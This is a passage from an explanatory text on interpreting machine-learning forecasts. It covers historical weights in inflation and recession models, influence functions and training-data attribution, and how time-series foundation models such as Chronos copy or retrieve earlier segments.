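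Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that an analyst could have deleted these implausible contributions and raised both forecasts out of deflation. But the same analyst might also have made the boosted trees' accurate forecast for 2020Q2 less accurate by deleting the contribution from 2008, reasoning that a pandemic is different from a banking crisis.

### Early 2021

Inflation was 4% in 2021Q1, and economists were arguing over whether it would last. The boosted trees, random forest, ordinary network and factor model all forecast roughly 3.6%, the average of the training data. Ridge regression gave most weight to the 2010s and forecast about 2%. Kernel ridge regression gave weight to both price surges of the 1970s and overshot. The structured network gave weight to the second surge, most of all 1979Q2, but also to the calm years after the Great Recession.

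According to the paper, the boosted trees' weights were spread rather evenly over the whole record. But in a policy brief on the same work, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel write that the model forecast inflation only modestly above 2% because it gave more weight to the last 30 years, when inflation was low and stable. The top 5% of quarters held 18% of the weight, compared with 49% for 2020Q3 and 5% if all the weights had been equal. Either description is fair, but they suggest different problems, either that the model had no good precedent or that it had a bad one.

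The networks then diverged in their forecasts for 2021Q2. The structured network gave weight to both inflation surges of the 1970s and forecast 5%. The ordinary network gave the 1970s almost no weight, favoured periods of falling inflation, and missed by 7.5 percentage points. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the 5% forecast accurate, but the monthly figures in *Who Saw It Coming?* imply about 7% for that quarter, so the forecast was about 2 points too low, though much closer than the ordinary network's.

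They also argue that by mid-2021 these weights would have given an analyst numerical support for expecting a repeat of the 1970s. But the ordinary network would have given her numerical support for expecting the opposite. She might also have remembered that the structured network had forecast deflation three quarters earlier, partly because it gave the 1970s negative weight.

By 2022Q2 every model except ridge regression gave high weight to the 1970s, but inflation was already at its peak, so this agreement came too late to serve as a warning. The models also differed on timing. The weights of the boosted trees and the ordinary network peaked at 1973Q3 and 1978Q4, as the two oil crises began, while those of kernel ridge regression peaked seven quarters later in each case.

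### Good stories and small errors

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare each model with an autoregression that forecasts the target using only its last four values. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by the autoregression's, so a number below 1 means the model's error was smaller than the autoregression's.

| Model | Inflation, 2020–24 | Inflation, 2021–24 | GDP growth, 2007–09 | GDP growth a year ahead, 2021–24 |
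|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 4.30 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 1.60 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Boosted trees | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary network | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Structured network | 1.36 | 0.90 | – | – |

The two models that gave weight to the 1970s in early 2021 had the lowest inflation errors from 2021 onwards. But they beat the autoregression by only 10% and 3%, and the boosted trees, which used the 1970s later, beat it by 1%. With 2020 included, the boosted trees were the best of the seven and the structured network was 36% worse than the autoregression. For growth a year ahead, ridge regression had the lowest error. Its recent forecasts stayed near the historical average and did not rely heavily on any one episode.

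Readers can sometimes spot an unreliable forecast from summary numbers alone, without knowing any history. The factor model's negative weights for 2020Q3 added up to −18.8, which should worry any reader, and its inflation errors were by far the largest. A high sum of weights is a less reliable warning sign. The ordinary network's weights added up to 3.18 when it badly misjudged inflation in 2020Q3, but also to 2.06 for the rise in unemployment in 2009Q1, which it forecast better than any other model.

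### Two histories of the Great Recession

For the Great Recession forecasts, the training data ended in early 2007. The factor model and the ordinary network were equally accurate on GDP growth, at 0.63, and only they forecast a clear contraction for 2008Q4, just after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. An analyst who looked only at the forecasts would have thought the two models agreed.

The network and the factor model had very different weights. The network gave positive weight to every major recession in the record, with some emphasis on 1974. The factor model also put large negative weights on expansions, so growth in good years lowered its forecast. In the 2026 version of the results, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report a turnover of 99.8 for the factor model and 6.8 for the network over the eleven quarters from 2007Q2 to 2009Q4. The factor model therefore averaged nine or ten per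 quarter, and the network less than one. Positive weights that add up to 1 can change by at most 2 in a quarter, even if they all move to different years.

The factor model's historical parallels changed so much each quarter that it would be hard to use them to explain its forecasts to a policymaker. The model's accuracy suggests that these changes were more of a problem for explaining the forecasts than for the forecasts themselves, at least until the recovery. For 2009Q4 it forecast growth above 6%, which was too high, while the other models did well. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that much of the excess came from negative weights on the recessions of the early 1980s, which turned past slumps into higher forecast growth. They find the optimism less surprising because the deep recessions of the 1970s and 1980s gave way to fast growth, but the model was mostly reversing the slumps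 rather than predicting a repeat of the booms that followed them.

### Recessions forecast for 2023 to 2025

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022. Using data up to that autumn, most of the models forecast zero or negative growth for 2023Q1. The random forest and the ordinary network gave much of their weight to the financial crisis of 2008 and to earlier periods of rapid rate rises. In forecasts made from May 2023, a version of kernel ridge regression built to forecast recessions gave an 89% probability of recession for August 2023 and another high probability for May 2024. Many human forecasters also drew the analogy with earlier rate rises, but the recession did not happen.

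In 2024 the forecasts from the random forest and the network worsened again. Both models predicted a mild contraction for 2025Q1, with heavy weight on 2008 and the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s. The random forest put the probability of recession in May 2025 at nearly 70% (almost 75% elsewhere in the same paper), and the network put it at 33%. A random forest's probability is the total weight it places on past recession months, so more than two-thirds of its weight fell on months that make up about an eighth of the record.

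Official estimates published during 2025 showed a small fall in GDP in the first quarter, followed by strong growth in the second. The forecast of a contraction therefore had the right sign. But GDP fell mainly because companies rushed in imports ahead of new tariffs, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Neither 2008 nor the early 1980s was a precedent for that rush.

The 70% recession probability looks too high, though one outcome cannot refute it. Hiring was weak in 2025, when employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month, and growth slowed to 0.5% at the end of the year during a long government shutdown, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March*. But growth recovered to 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits,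 State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

### Analogy or persistence

A large weight on a past quarter does not always mean that the model used a historical parallel. *LGB+*, which splits each weight into a linear part and a tree part, gives an example. Its model forecast that unemployment would rise by 0.98 percentage points in 2009Q2, and the actual rise was 1.03. The year from 2008Q2 to 2009Q1 had the largest weight, 0.350, mostly from the linear part.

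The heaviest year is the one just before the forecast. Unemployment had been rising fast, and fast rises tend to continue, so the model was extending a trend. The next heaviest year, from 1974Q4 to 1975Q3, had a weight of 0.241 from both parts and looks much more like a precedent. An analyst who saw only the totals could easily mistake the heaviest year for a precedent too.

The model forecast a change of 0.72 in the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates for 2024Q4, and the actual change was 0.93. Here the weight came mainly from the tree part. The two most heavily weighted years were 1981Q1–1981Q4 (0.154) and 1981Q2–1982Q1 (0.152), which are effectively one precedent because they share three of their four quarters.

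The model behind these examples was 32% more accurate than the autoregression at forecasting next-quarter unemployment before the pandemic, and 41% less accurate after it. *LGB+* attributes much of the trouble with forecasts of real activity after 2022 to the model's linear part. Some of its inputs, such as the production of nondurable materials, had fallen before earlier recessions and now signalled a recession that did not happen. Shuffling each variable and measuring the change in error identified these inputs, which the weights on past quarters would not have done.

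### Hindsight

A reader can find a reason for almost any set of weights once the outcome is known. *LGB+* calls it economically sensible that the housing crisis of 2007–08 has almost no weight in the forecast of housing starts for 2022Q3, since bad loans caused that crash and high interest rates caused the slowdown of 2022. This may well be right, but a reader could also have called a large weight sensible, because the crisis was the worst housing slump in the record. A fairer test would be to list the episodes that would count as good precedents before looking at the weights.

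The charts make it easier to see stories in the weights. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues plot most weights as four-quarter averages, which turns a weight of 0.2 on one quarter into 0.05 on each of four. A model that drew on one odd quarter can then look as if it drew on a whole episode. They also fade some lines for legibility, especially those of models with high turnover, whose weights are the hardest to fit into a story. They discuss a handful of the 17 quarters in the pandemic test, chosen because they knew something interesting had happened in them.

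*Who Saw It Coming?*, by contrast, imposes the 1970s on a simple model of inflation. It gives the model data only up to December 2020, then corrects the forecasts by the errors the same kind of model would have made from February 1978 to January 1979. The corrected forecast for 2021 averages 6.83%, compared with actual average inflation of 6.93%. But the study chose those twelve months because they resembled early 2021, which had not yet happened in December 2020. It also cites an index of supply-chain pressure as a signal available at the time, although the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first published that index in January 2022.

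The case for the 1970s analogy has some support beyond hindsight. Oil prices were visibly recovering in December 2020, the study reports similar gains with many other reference periods, and its author says he made high forecasts from the same analogy in May 2021. This evidence doesn't show how many other analogies looked equally good at the time but gave poor forecasts.

Revised data are a less obvious source of hindsight. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) points out that an influential earlier comparison of machine-learning forecasts used revised figures throughout. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do not say they used figures as first published. Revisions can be large. The estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.6% before Wiseman reported 2.1% in June, and BEA had raised it to 2.5% by September. An analyst working at the time would have had different inputs and so might have found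 different precedents.

She would also want to know how far to trust the weights, but confidence bands for them are still future work. For the ordinary network there is a partial substitute, because its weights are averages over 30 separately trained versions. Plotting the weights from all 30 would show whether the versions agree on 1979 or whether a few of them account for the peak. It would not show how the weights might differ if history had gone slightly differently, which matters more when the record contains only two oil crises.

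## Which past data changed the forecast

To find out what the same models would have forecast without the 1970s in their training data, an analyst has to leave those quarters out and fit the models again. The resulting change in the forecast is the *removal influence* of those quarters, and it can't be worked out from the weights on the 1970s.

### A large contribution with a small effect

The regression worked by hand earlier fitted a line through the origin to (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), giving a forecast of 8.286 for an input of 4. The third pair contributed 6.0 of that forecast, but its removal influence was only 1.886, because refitting the line without it lowers the forecast to 6.4.

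The influence of (3, 7) is smaller than its contribution because the other two pairs already imply a value at input 3. The line fitted to them has a slope of (1×2 + 2×3)/(1 + 4) = 1.6, so it passes through 4.8 there. Adding a pair at (3, 4.8) would leave that line unchanged, so deleting (3, 7) has the same effect as lowering its outcome from 7 to 4.8, a drop of 2.2. Each unit of that drop lowers the forecast by the pair's weight, 0.857, so the forecast falls by 0.857 × 2.2 = 1.886.

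We can find the 2.2 without refitting. With all three pairs, the line passes through 6.214 at input 3, so the pair's *residual*, its outcome minus its fitted value, is 0.786. When the outcome falls by one unit, the fitted value follows it down by 3 × 3/14 = 0.643, which is the pair's weight in its own fit. The residual therefore shrinks by 0.357 per unit and reaches zero after 0.786/0.357 = 2.2 units. In general,

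removal influence = weight × residual / (1 − leverage),

where *leverage* is a case's weight in its own fitted value. (This is the usual statistical meaning of the word, not the sum of weights that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call leverage.) The formula is exact for least squares, and for ridge regression with a fixed λ.

| Past case | Contribution | Residual | Weight × residual | Removal influence |
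|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.571 | −0.071 | −0.020 | −0.022 |
| (2, 3) | 1.714 | −1.143 | −0.653 | −0.914 |
| (3, 7) | 6.000 | 0.786 | 0.673 | 1.886 |

The middle pair contributes a positive amount, but its presence lowers the forecast by 0.914 because it lies below the line and pulls the slope down. If the third pair had been (3, 4.8), it would still have had the largest weight and contributed 4.1 of a forecast of 6.4, but deleting it would not have changed the forecast. A case that the model fits perfectly has no removal influence, however large its weight. It may still be a good precedent, since it agrees with what the rest of the record implies.

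### Estimating the change without refitting

The New England engineer has 87,409 cases. If her network takes ten minutes to train, retraining it once for each case would take about 20 months. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a tool from the statistics of the 1970s. Instead of deleting a case, they ask what would happen if it counted slightly less in training. The best-fitting internal numbers would shift a little, and so would the forecast. The *influence function* is the rate of that shift, and scaling it up to a whole case gives an estimate:

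removal influence ≈ −g_new · H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i is a *gradient*, a list of how fast the training error on case i changes with each internal number, and g_new is the same list for the new forecast. H is the *curvature*, which measures how steeply the total training error rises as the internal numbers move away from the best fit. If the other cases leave little room for a number to vary, the error rises steeply and removing one case hardly changes that number. For a network with a million internal numbers, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang use a procedure that never writes it out.

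Most published versions use the model's error on a test case instead of its forecast. They show whether a past case made the model more or less accurate on that test case, but calculating the error requires the actual outcome, and tomorrow's demand is not yet known. Because g_new as defined here uses the forecast, the engineer can ask whether a past day raised or lowered it.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one of its mistakes and retrained the classifier without each image in turn. The estimates closely matched the actual effects.

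In the three-point regression, the estimate is weight × residual, without the division by 1 − leverage. It is nearly right for the first pair but much too small for the third, at 0.673 instead of 1.886, because the formula uses the curvature with the case still in the data, and the third pair alone supplies 9/14 of that curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing factor. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from classifiers of images, emails and sounds, plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version came close to it. The correction matters most when a model has about as many adjustable numbers as training cases, or more, which is common in neural networks.

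### When the model saw the case

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives two identical training cases the same score. But a network learns in steps, each based on a small batch of cases, and its builders often stop before the fit has settled. The effect of a case can then depend on which step used it.

A simple model might consist of a single number, its forecast of peak demand. Each training step moves that number a tenth of the way towards one past day's peak. A day with a peak 1,000 megawatts above the current forecast raises it by 100 megawatts. Each later step moves the forecast towards another day's peak and removes a tenth of the remaining effect, leaving 35 megawatts after ten steps and half a megawatt after fifty. If the same day had come last in training, its full effect would remain.

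Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate this kind of effect for real networks, using a formula that dates from 2019. They ask how the final model would differ if one case had been missing from one training step and all other steps had used the same data. For a forecast, the formula is

effect ≈ −η g_new · (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) g_i,

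where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. There is one bracket for each later step, with that step's own curvature. In the single-number model, every bracket is 0.9.

Cases seen early in training can have a lasting influence. In a language model with 410 million internal numbers, Wang and colleagues estimated that the influence of training cases was high very briefly at the start of training, low for a long stretch and then higher again towards the end. They also found that choosing the training text carefully during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. Early cases probably matter because they shape how the network learns from later ones.

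"Early" and "late" refer to the order of training, not calendar dates, and many builders shuffle that order. But if an operator updates her network every week with the newest data, the network trains on last week's days last. Those days could strongly influence the forecast for that reason alone, even if they look nothing like tomorrow.

### One value in many windows

Suppose the engineer suspects that a faulty meter reading at 3 p.m. on a day in 2019 has affected tomorrow's forecast. Her cases are 192 hours long, so the reading appears in 192 of them. If she cuts it out and closes the gap, 4 p.m. follows directly after 2 p.m., and every later hour is out of step with the daily cycle. If she drops every case that contains it, she also drops many good readings. *TimeInf* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 training windows of 100 values each, where removing one value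 this way discards a tenth of the training data.

The method leaves the sequence intact. It computes an influence score for each whole window, then gives each value the average score of the windows that contain it. With windows of 100 values, neighbouring values share 99 of their windows, so their scores will be almost equal. The method is therefore better suited to finding a suspicious stretch of the record than a single hour. Because it averages the windows' effects instead of adding them up, the score does not estimate how far the forecast would move if the value were removed.

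Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly by using it to find anomalies, such as faults in spacecraft data or unusual road traffic. They reasoned that an anomaly is hard to predict from normal data, so it should have an unusually large influence on the model's prediction of itself. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random anomalous value gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

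| Dataset | TimeInf | Dropping all windows with the value | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCR (mixed series) | 0.79 | not completed | 0.74 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| NAB-Traffic | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

TimeInf had the highest AUC on all five main datasets, though mostly by small margins. On the server data it took 21 seconds, compared with more than four hours for dropping windows and refitting. It had the highest F1, which scores the final list of flagged values, on only two of the five. On seven further datasets it never had the highest AUC, and Isolation Forest, an older method that ignores the order of the values, beat it on five of them. Zhang and colleagues blame faulty labels in those seven datasets and show some convincing examples. But they looked for faulty labels where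 their method had done badly, and the five main datasets may have some too.

Their forecasting test is more relevant here. They trained a linear model on data on road traffic, solar power, electricity and exchange rates, then removed blocks of training data, starting with those scored as most helpful. On the traffic data, removing 30% of the blocks lowered R², the share of variation that the forecasts explain, by more than 10%. Removing the 30% that rival methods ranked as most helpful lowered it by less than 2%. When they removed the least helpful blocks first, the ranking worked on most datasets but not on solar power. Both versions of the test scored whole blocks, so they support influence functions for linear forecasters but not the averaging step specific to TimeInf.

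Overlap also makes influential data look unimportant. Suppose the three-point regression had contained the pair (3, 7) twice. The forecast would be 8.696, and deleting one copy would lower it by only 0.41, because the other copy would keep the line close to where it was. Deleting both would lower it to 6.4, a fall of about 2.3. The two separate influences add up to 0.82, about a third of the true effect. Windows that start an hour apart are nearly copies, so an analyst who removes them one at a time could conclude that a severe winter had no effect on the network. To measure its effect, she has to remove the whole winter at once. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that ordinary influence estimates can be poor for groups, because removing many cases can change the model a lot. Their correction accounts for how the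 cases in a group interact, and it improved the estimates for linear models.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Time Series Data Valuation on Time Series Foundation Models*, score data for time-series foundation models by adding it rather than removing it. They train the finished model for one more step on a single block of 100 values and measure how much its error on other data changes. To test these scores, they trained three foundation models further on either the best-scoring or the worst-scoring half of each of five datasets. The best half gave a lower squared error than the worst in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower error than the full dataset in nine. On electricity demand, for example, one model's error was 0.85 with the best half, 1.28 with the worst and 0.98 with all the data. The scores measure a block's general value for further training, so they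 are useful for choosing data, but the engineer could not use them to explain why tomorrow's forecast is 20,000 megawatts or to identify which of the original training series shaped the model.

### Similar texts and influential texts

The clearest large-scale evidence that similar and influential data differ comes from language models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages. For 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they searched the passages in two ways. One search, BM25, looked for passages that shared words with the question and answer. The other used gradients to estimate which passages had influenced the model's answer. The gradient-based search builds on TracIn, a simpler method that multiplies the gradients of two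 texts and adds up the results over several saved stages of training.

Word matching put a passage that stated the fact in its top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for the gradient search. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each passage. Passages from the gradient search raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and those from word matching by 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those the gradient search picked.

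One example suggests why. The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa. The top passage from the gradient search was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The passage didn't mention Shumye's death, but it may have strengthened the model's association between the name and Ethiopia, from which it could guess the city. Other results were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top passage for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

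This test favours the gradient search, because one more training step is a move along a gradient. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. Chang and colleagues couldn't test removal directly, because that would have meant retraining the whole model. They found that the two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer, so the difference may be smaller in today's models.

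A newer paper, *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that did remove data and retrain. Lee and colleagues trained small language models on web text mixed with arithmetic in several formats. Worked examples, code and plain sentences all showed the same kind of calculation, but only the worked examples matched the test's format. Once the model was beginning to learn the skill, they continued training without one of the formats. Without worked examples it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 139 without code and about 144 without sentences. An analyst who judged similarity by the calculation would have expected all three formats to matter.

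The worked examples were also more than twice as common in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of the training text as in the training data overall, so even texts in the right format could help or harm the model's predictions. Koh and Liang had similarly found that some training pictures of a 7 made their image classifier *less* likely to recognise another 7. A forecaster might likewise find that a cold Wednesday very similar to tomorrow had made the forecast worse, though nobody seems to have run the equivalent removal test on a large forecasting model.

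### How far to trust the estimates in deep networks

Influence functions assume that training has reached the single best fit, which seldom happens with deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. They also varied with the training penalty and the choice of test image. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examines the procedures that researchers use to check the estimates. Networks trained twice on the same data usually differ, and if these random differences are larger than the effect of removing one case, even a perfect estimate will seem to fail the check.

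Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dealt with both problems. They fixed every random choice in training, so that only the data could change the result, and then calculated the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. When they removed a random 1% of the training images from a small network, their predictions of its errors correlated with the actual errors at 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model trained further on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%. Explaining a single prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

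Training-path methods that need less compute have a more basic fault. Most assume that each training step follows the gradient directly, but builders usually train networks with AdamW, which also uses gradients from earlier steps and adjusts the step size for each internal number. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared the methods' estimates with the actual effect of removing a case from one training step. Correcting the assumption raised the correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for a small language model, but for an image network trained with a high learning rate, the correlation was still only 0.09. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that remained after the case.

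MAGIC also works poorly on long training runs. Lee and colleagues applied it to a model trained from scratch for 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growing values made the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

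Even the accurate rankings applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random starting point, the batch size or the training procedure, the new ranking of individual pieces of text barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). The pattern across formats persisted. If forecasting networks behave the same way, a claim that one Wednesday in 2018 raised tomorrow's forecast may be true of the engineer's current network but false of the next one she trains. A claim about cold snaps in general would be more likely to hold for both.

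With a small network, she can check such a claim directly. She could leave out one cold snap and every window that overlaps it, train 20 networks on the rest from different random starting points, and compare their average forecast with that of 20 networks trained on the full record. At ten minutes each, the 40 networks would take less than seven hours to train. The comparison would show what her training method usually learns from the cold snap. To find out what the network behind tomorrow's forecast learned from it, she would have to repeat that network's training with the same random choices, leaving out only the cold snap.

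## Forecasters that copy or retrieve earlier segments

Some forecasting models use an earlier stretch of data directly when they compute a forecast. For these models, the explanation "it resembles this earlier stretch" can describe how the forecast was computed, and an analyst can check it without retraining the model.

### Context parroting

The simplest such forecaster is an algorithm called context parroting, which Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, propose as a baseline for judging larger models. It searches only its own input, also called the context:

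1. Take the last D values of the input.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from them to every earlier run of D values, leaving out runs that overlap them.
3. Pick the closest run.
4. Copy everything that followed it, up to the end of the input. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copy.

Suppose the input is 3, 7, 9, 4, 2, 5, 6, 3, 7, 8 and D is 3. The last three values are (3, 7, 8). The closest earlier run is (3, 7, 9), at a distance of 1, and the next closest is (2, 5, 6), at a distance of 3. The forecast copies the values that followed the closest run, 4, 2, 5, 6, 3, 7, 8, and then repeats them. This is essentially Lorenz's method of analogues, but it matches a window instead of a single state and uses the model's own input as the record.

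The precedent fully explains the first forecast value, which is 4 because 4 followed (3, 7, 9). If that 4 had been a 10, the forecast would have started with 10. The precedent is weaker for longer horizons, because from the fifth step on the algorithm is copying (3, 7, 8), the present window itself.

Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with six foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but make small errors grow quickly. Each method was given 512 values and forecast the next 300. Parroting had the lowest average error, and its forecasts best preserved the long-run shape of the data. In a version of the test with very little added noise, its forecasts stayed close to the true values for about 2.2 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow 2.7-fold), compared with 1.7 for Chronos and 0.8 for its successor, Chronos-Bolt. Parroting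 needed about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

On four other kinds of data the results were closer. These are mean absolute errors over 50 steps for parroting and three of the six models:

| Data | Parroting | Chronos | Chronos-Bolt | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.567 | 0.382 |
| Heartbeats | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.752 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.349 | 0.213 |
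| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.961 | 0.004 |

Zhang and Gilpin write that parroting outperforms the foundation models on these tasks too, which slightly overstates the results. Moirai did better on turbulence, and by squared error it also did better on heartbeats. Squared error gives large misses heavy weight, so it probably favours models whose forecasts flatten out over ones that predict a particular swing.

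Like Lorenz's method, the algorithm needs close matches, which are rare when a system can vary in many ways. Parroting also assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout. If electricity demand is drifting upwards, a forecast copied from last month repeats that month's lower level as well as its shape.

### Does Chronos copy?

Zhang and Gilpin based the algorithm on the behaviour of Chronos. They report that it often forecasts chaotic systems this way. In their example, Chronos was given 512 values of one variable from the Lorenz equations. Its forecast closely matched the values that came after an earlier stretch similar to the latest one.

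A match between a forecast and an earlier segment is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. If the segment is a good precedent, the true series will also follow it for a while, and so will the forecast of any accurate model, whether or not it copies. The forecasts of a copying model and an accurate one will differ only once the true series departs from the earlier segment, because the copying model will keep following that segment.

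Some evidence of this kind comes from *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Amazon, which developed Chronos. It shows three examples in which Chronos reproduced three different continuations from earlier in its input. The researchers also examined the model's *attention*, the weights that control how much each position in the input feeds into the calculation. When they made an input by repeating a stretch of a chaotic series, Chronos put almost all its attention on the most relevant part.

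Attention is only suggestive evidence of copying, because later steps in a network can discard what earlier ones picked up. Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* that attention may not reliably measure causal influence. But together with the copied continuations, it is fairly good evidence that Chronos copies when its input contains a close match.

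On short inputs, Chronos beat the parroting algorithm, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos was continuing the local trend rather than copying. An analyst therefore can't assume that any particular Chronos forecast is a copy.

She can rule out some precedents, though. The version of Chronos in these tests reads at most 512 values, which is about 21 days of hourly demand. If it forecasts a cold Wednesday in January, it may have copied a day from earlier that month or late December, but not one from the previous winter, which was not in its input. Even Time-MoE, another of the six models, reads only 4,096 values, or a little under six months.

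### The same neighbour for Chronos and Chronos-Bolt

Chronos-Bolt is a useful comparison because it has the same underlying network design as Chronos, a similar size and similar training data. On the repeated chaotic stretch, it spread its attention broadly over the input, and its forecast was much less accurate than Chronos's.

Yu and colleagues trace the difference to how the models encode numbers. Chronos sorts values into a fixed set of bins and learns a separate representation for each bin, much as a language model does for words. Values that are close together can have quite distinct representations, which helps attention single out an exact match. Chronos-Bolt uses a smooth function, so nearby values get similar representations and attention spreads across them. The standard version of Chronos-Bolt also groups values into blocks of 16, which can distort repeating patterns. For example,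 a daily cycle in hourly data lines up with the blocks only every second day. When Yu and colleagues removed this second difference by training a version that processes one value at a time, its attention was still spread out.

The models also differ when similar past cases led to different outcomes. Yu and colleagues generated a series that jumped at random between 0 and 1. Chronos, which is trained to give each bin a probability, forecast either 0 or 1. Chronos-Bolt, which is trained to minimise an error that favours the median, forecast values in between. If half the good matches in a demand record led to a high peak and half to a low one, a Chronos forecast might closely match one group, while a Chronos-Bolt forecast might resemble nothing in the record. Chronos draws its forecasts at random, so a second run could follow the other group. An analyst who averages 20 runs, as some researchers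 do, may be averaging copies of several different stretches.

Copying can produce a plainly wrong forecast. Yu and colleagues built a wave that grows and then dies away, and asked Chronos and Chronos-Bolt to continue it from a point in the second half. In a simplified version, the successive peaks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. A model that copies would match the latest 2 to the earlier 2, which was followed by a 3, and so forecast growth while the wave is shrinking. Chronos made this mistake, but Chronos-Bolt correctly forecast a decline.

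A search for the stretch most like the latest peak would return the same neighbour for both models. That neighbour would explain Chronos's forecast very well, because it shows where the false growth came from and lets a reader see that the wave was rising then and is falling now. It would be a bad explanation for Chronos-Bolt, which forecast the opposite of what followed the neighbour. The example is artificial, and Yu and colleagues call it highly context-specific, but it shows that how well a neighbour explains a forecast depends on the model, even when the data are identical.

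### A segment of the input is not a training case

A stretch that Chronos copies is both a past case and part of the input. Explaining a forecast by that stretch attributes the forecast to particular time steps, so the explanation is also a feature attribution. Widener and colleagues use a standard feature attribution method that divides the input into equal segments, replaces some of them with zeros or an average, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the forecast.

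For a model that copies, such a method should assign credit to both the matching window, which determines where the model copies from, and the continuation, which supplies the values. Blanking out either one would change the forecast, so an analyst could not tell from the scores alone which stretch played which role.

Identifying the copied stretch doesn't show which training data shaped the model. The engineer's December demand was never in the training data of a foundation model that she downloaded the year before, so it has no removal influence. The model learned from its training data to look for repeats and copy them. Zhang and Gilpin compare this skill to *induction heads*, parts of a language model that complete repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the latest word is "A", an induction head predicts "B". They suggest that induction heads are why language models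 can forecast numbers they were never trained on. A language model that forecasts demand by copying last Wednesday's demand might have learned to do this entirely from ordinary text.

### Fetching cases from outside the input

Retrieval-augmented forecasters get around the limited length of the input by searching a database for similar windows and passing them to the model. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Tire, Taga and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version called RAF. In the engineer's case, RAF would find the past week most similar to the present one, standardise that week and the day that followed it, and shift them up or down so that their end meets the start of the present week. It would then join them to the present week to form one long series for the model to continue. A day from last January would then be part of the input, where the model could copy it. RAF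 reduced the average error of point forecasts by between 4.5% and 12.4% for four foundation models.

Other systems bring in the cases at a different point. According to *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026), TS-RAG weights the retrieved windows and their continuations before the model makes its prediction. The method in *SteerCast* (2026) uses a retrieved case to adjust the forecaster's internal state.

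*ECHO* keeps the cases out of the foundation model altogether and uses them to correct its forecast afterwards. The correction is

corrected forecast = F + g × (C − F),

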